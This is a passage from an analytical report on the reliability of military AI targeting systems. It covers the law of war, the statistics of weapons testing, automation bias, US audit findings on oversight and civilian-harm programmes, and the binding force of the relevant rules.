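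Commanders may have no legal duty to examine the machine themselves. A state must review the legality of a weapon before adopting it. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2026) that commanders may then assume the weapon is lawful, provided they respect any limits set by the review or the instructions for use.

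Boothby also states the best objection to relying on tests, which is that a system may give right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning may later produce a disastrous error. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them would have passed any test in which only the wolves stood in snow.

The opposing case also rests on an attacker's legal duties. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. They must also refrain from attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These duties apply to each attack separately. Even if a system is right 99 percent of the time, its record doesn't show whether a particular target is one of the exceptions. A bare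 "military" label also gives the commander no way to estimate the harm or the advantage.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, took a position close to this in 2021, when it called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Because this standard concerns the weapon's effects, a commander might meet it by knowing what kinds of object would trigger the weapon and where it could strike, without knowing how the software weighs each pixel. The Red Cross and the supporters of testing may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

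An explanation is most useful for showing where errors are concentrated. Suppose a system wrongly labels 10 of 1,000 buildings as military, and all 10 are among the 100 that nobody has photographed in the past year. The overall error rate is 1 percent, but it is 10 percent for those 100 buildings and zero for the rest. Someone who knew the system relied on old records would check those 100 first. Testers could find the same pattern without an explanation, but only if they thought to group the results by the age of the images.

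Another advantage of human decisions, according to Boothby, is that people can identify and understand a person's mistake and learn from it quickly. Kovite's evidence weakens this argument, because the person may sincerely give the wrong reason for the mistake. Still, investigators can question people, and they questioned dozens after the Vincennes shootdown. If nobody can work out why a learned model failed, its developers can't be sure that retraining has fixed the problem.

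The word "feasible" probably settles much of the dispute. A crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile can do little except rely on a system with a good record, so the evidence from tests has to be good. A planner choosing fixed buildings as targets a week ahead can look at a recent photograph, so even an excellent test record is no reason to skip it.

### What a run of successful tests proves

Everyone in this dispute wants good test results, but it takes a surprising number of trials to show that a failure is rare. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers then look for the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

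(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) After 300 trials without a failure, this figure, called the *95 percent upper bound*, is about 1 percent, as in the earlier example of an operator counting correct alarms. It takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails no more than once in 10,000.

The bound means that if the true failure rate were higher than 1 percent, a run of 300 successes would be unlikely. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 1 percent, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the tests.

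One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 percent, and testers would need about 474 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 percent. A system that meets a 1 percent requirement will often fail a test that requires 300 trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 200 trials on average has only a 22 percent chance of passing, and one that fails once in 1,000 has a 74 percent chance.

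Developers have a reason to repeat a test when a system fails it. A system that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its developer can run the 300-trial test ten times and report only the best result, the chance of a perfect score rises to about 40 percent. Buyers therefore need to know about every test, including those the system failed.

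Real operations rarely provide enough trials either. If Patriot had shot down none of the 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that would have shown only that the risk to each flight was below about one in 14,000. The actual rate of shootdowns was lower than that, so a system just as dangerous as Patriot could have gone through the invasion without shooting down any.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers run 10 scenarios 30 times each, and the software always gives the same result in the same scenario. They record 300 successes but have only 10 independent results, so the upper bound is 26 percent instead of 1 percent. This mistake is easy to make with simulations, because a computer can repeat a scenario thousands of times.

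Boothby raises a further problem with systems made of several linked programs. Suppose five programs are each right 99 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and the final result is right only if all five are. The final result is then right about 95 percent of the time. If the errors are related, the figure could be higher or lower, so testers have to run the complete chain to find out.

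Boothby suggests that states may need to set a minimum level of trustworthiness for each use of AI. The use of force would generally need a high score, and a decision to use nuclear weapons might need ten out of ten. No test could establish a score of ten, because the upper bound on the failure rate stays above zero however many trials succeed. Taken literally, his standard would rule out using AI in that decision.

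### Why a test result expires

A test result applies only to the system tested, in the conditions of the test. According to the Lieber Institute article, legal reviews likewise normally cover only the intended circumstances of use, and the user needs new legal advice if those circumstances change. Boothby thinks testers of AI would have to reproduce the kind, source and amount of data that the system will receive, as well as the tasks it will perform.

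If a system succeeds in all 280 trials in the desert and all 20 in wooded hills, the combined results rule out an overall failure rate above 1 percent, but the 20 trials in the hills rule out only failure rates above 14 percent there. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that nobody can reliably predict how trained systems will behave outside the conditions of their training. The group accepts that the military case for autonomy is serious. It is mainly concerned about extending automated targeting from air defence, where conditions are relatively constrained, to cities and ground combat.

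A capable enemy is harder to allow for than terrain. Testers usually sample conditions more or less at random, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which the system fails and then creates them. A decoy that fools the software every time might turn up once in 10,000 trials. If the enemy discovers the decoy and uses it in half of all engagements, the failure rate becomes at least 50 percent. The 30,000 trials correctly measured the failure rate, but only for conditions in which nobody was trying to cause failures. Teams that play the enemy and search for weaknesses can help, though they may not find the same ones the enemy does.

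Frequent software updates can make test results out of date before testing is finished. A test range that could run 100 realistic trials a day would need 300 days for 30,000 trials. If developers retrained the model every month, they would replace it about ten times in that period. With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes show that an update affects only one function and keep the test results for the others. Retraining a learned model can change nearly all its weights at once, so it is harder to justify keeping any of the old results.

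A system could warn its operator when it is no longer working as it did in the tests. Boothby wants testers to check whether it does so reliably, whatever the cause, including bias, hacking, corrupted software and deception by the AI. He adds that testers must have a complete list of such causes and test for all of them. Testers cannot meet this requirement, because they cannot list causes that no one has thought of.

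### Testing the crew and the machine together

Testers can't find out how often a crew will fire at the wrong target by testing the machine and the crew separately. Suppose software mislabels 2 percent of objects, and in a separate test where half the labels are wrong, operators catch 90 percent of the errors. These figures suggest that operators will miss wrong labels on 0.2 percent of objects. In service, errors are much rarer, so the same operators may stop looking for them and catch only 30 percent. They would then miss wrong labels on 1.4 percent of objects, seven times as many. Patriot's developers made a similar assumption about its operators, and a joint test would have shown whether it was true.

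Testing operators and software together is slow. To show that operators miss no more than 1 percent of the software's errors, testers would need to see them catch about 300 in a row. If the software is wrong once in every 50 cases, that means 15,000 cases, or 250 hours at a minute each. Testers could save time by planting more errors, but people seem to catch a larger share of a machine's mistakes when it makes them often, so the test would overstate how well the operators do. Dividing the 250 hours among many crews would avoid this problem but hide differences between the crews.

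Airport screening machines occasionally insert a false image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a real bag, then show the screener whether he or she caught it. An army could do the same by planting known errors in routine work, well away from any live weapon. This would give operators feedback they otherwise rarely get and measure how well they catch errors under normal conditions, though only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

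### What American audits found

The United States publishes more about how it tests weapons than most countries do, and its recent audits describe a shrinking capacity to test them. The Pentagon's operational test office oversees trials meant to show whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop functions that the law didn't require. *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list.

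Staff told GAO's auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made soldiers more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The staff have an interest in saying that the cuts did harm, but GAO agreed that effective oversight would be difficult if the shortages continued.

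A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), examined Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, partly so that soldiers will adopt them faster. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. In 2022 it set out 64 tasks for putting Responsible AI into practice, and Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 were still incomplete in April 2026.

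The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to help different parts of the department solve problems together didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025 and still had no charter. GAO recommended that the department write a charter and deal with the staffing problem, and the department agreed. Its record gives some reason to doubt that it will follow through, because an earlier GAO recommendation to set a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce was still open in September 2025.

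GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after it entered service. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Responsible AI principles. But most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

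The answer about monitoring is the most worrying, because test results stop applying when conditions change, and monitoring is how anyone would notice. But ten projects can't represent all 378, and GAO examined how the department manages AI without measuring any system's error rate. A well-staffed office could still approve a bad system, and some of the projects may have tested their software thoroughly without the central office's help.

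Monitoring also requires somebody to find out what a strike hit. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for preventing, investigating and responding to civilian casualties. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), dated 13 May, assessed how well the department had carried it out. (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, and the inspector general is its internal watchdog.)

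Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the inspector general found the department had made progress until early 2025, then wound down parts of the plan. Officials had proposed major changes, but Hegseth had not announced a decision. Meetings stopped, staff left or moved to other jobs, and some funding ended. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the department "may not comply" with its own legally required civilian-harm policy. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the department remained committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that restructuring had caused some of the disruption.

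A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection called the inspector general's review a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the Pentagon might partly restore the programme.

The military stopped funding a database of civilian harm, which is probably the most damaging cut for anyone trying to judge a targeting system. Without such records, a system can seem reliable because nobody has counted its errors. If 1,000 strikes produce no recorded mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3 percent when every mistake would have been recorded, but 1.5 percent when only one in five would have been. The Intercept noted that around the time of the review, the commander of the war in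 Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body that can't write legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that they warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The list includes nobody from the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how well any system works.

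### Secrecy on top of opacity

Good evidence that a system is reliable may exist but be classified. Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, describes this problem in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. The first box is the AI, whose reasoning even its users may not be able to follow. The second is the national security system around it, which keeps the public, most of Congress and the courts from learning what the AI does and how well it works. Deeks worries that officials may no longer understand secret programmes well enough to make sure they are lawful and competent, as outsiders normally rely on them to do.

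Her argument is a problem for both sides of the dispute about explanations, because neither a test record nor an explanation can reassure people who aren't allowed to see it. Secrecy also makes it easier to report a favourable test and leave out earlier unfavourable ones.

In February 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General issued an advisory recommending that the department standardise its targeting terms and adopt other good practices. The rest of the advisory is classified, and no redacted version is available. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned a system's error rate in each kind of terrain would know where to hide. But those error rates would also help a legislator decide whether to fund the system.

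Inspectors general and cleared members of Congress can examine secret records on the public's behalf. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that in September 2026, after the reports about Minab and the Chinese ship, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access and for the public to learn more of what the inspectors found. The senators relied on press reports and didn't independently establish the failures. Their reliance on the press is some evidence for Deeks's argument, because all three are senior and they include the top Democrats on the intelligence and armed services committees.

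### What the rules require and whom they bind

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Trained operators must be able to understand the display easily and see the system's status, and their training must cover what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions. The directive doesn't require operators to understand how the software reaches each output, so it is closer to the view that reliability and known limits are enough.

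In return, it requires extensive testing. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and testers must recheck the safety features after changes to the system. These requirements are right, given how quickly test results become outdated, but meeting them depends partly on the test office that has just lost much of its staff.

The word "appropriate" gives the department wide discretion. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that this kind of judgment requires a robust understanding of a system's operating limits, gained through development, testing and training. His reading is sensible, but the directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum time for a decision. It applies to weapon systems, including Patriot and Aegis. Planning software such as Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't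 fire, probably falls largely outside it.

| Document | What it asks | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions | Attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets | States that have ratified it, which excludes the United States, Israel and Iran |
| Directive 3000.09 | Operators must understand the display and the system's limits | The U.S. Defense Department |
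| Responsible AI memo of 2021 | Projects should follow six principles, including oversight and monitoring | Unclear, since the department treats it as guidance |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Users should understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias | Nobody legally |
| Draft text under the UN weapons convention | States should reduce automation bias among users | Nobody unless states turn it into a protocol and accept it |

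States outside the 1977 protocol must still follow customary law, which binds states because they generally accept it as law. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. None of these binding rules mentions automation bias or explanations, so lawyers have to work out what "feasible" means for an officer looking at a score.

Directive 3000.09 binds the people who build and use American weapons, but it is an internal order that the department can revise or withdraw without a vote in Congress. The 2021 memo has even less force. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told KJZZ that it isn't a department instruction, though the department has signalled that people should implement it.

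Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the congressional armed services committees in June that federal law doesn't clearly prohibit an AI weapon from choosing and killing a person without real human control. The same month, a senator introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which has no legal force unless it becomes law.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the international document that addresses operators most directly. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Under the declaration, states should give people who use or approve military AI enough training to understand its limits, make judgments that fit the situation and reduce the risk of automation bias. It covers military AI in general, including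 decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 may miss. But it is explicitly not legally binding, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to think training alone would be enough.

Automation bias also appears in a draft text on autonomous weapons that government experts have negotiated in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The experts had to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The convention's member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. A new protocol binds only the states that accept it, and it takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. A protocol adopted at that conference therefore couldn't have bound any state in 2026.
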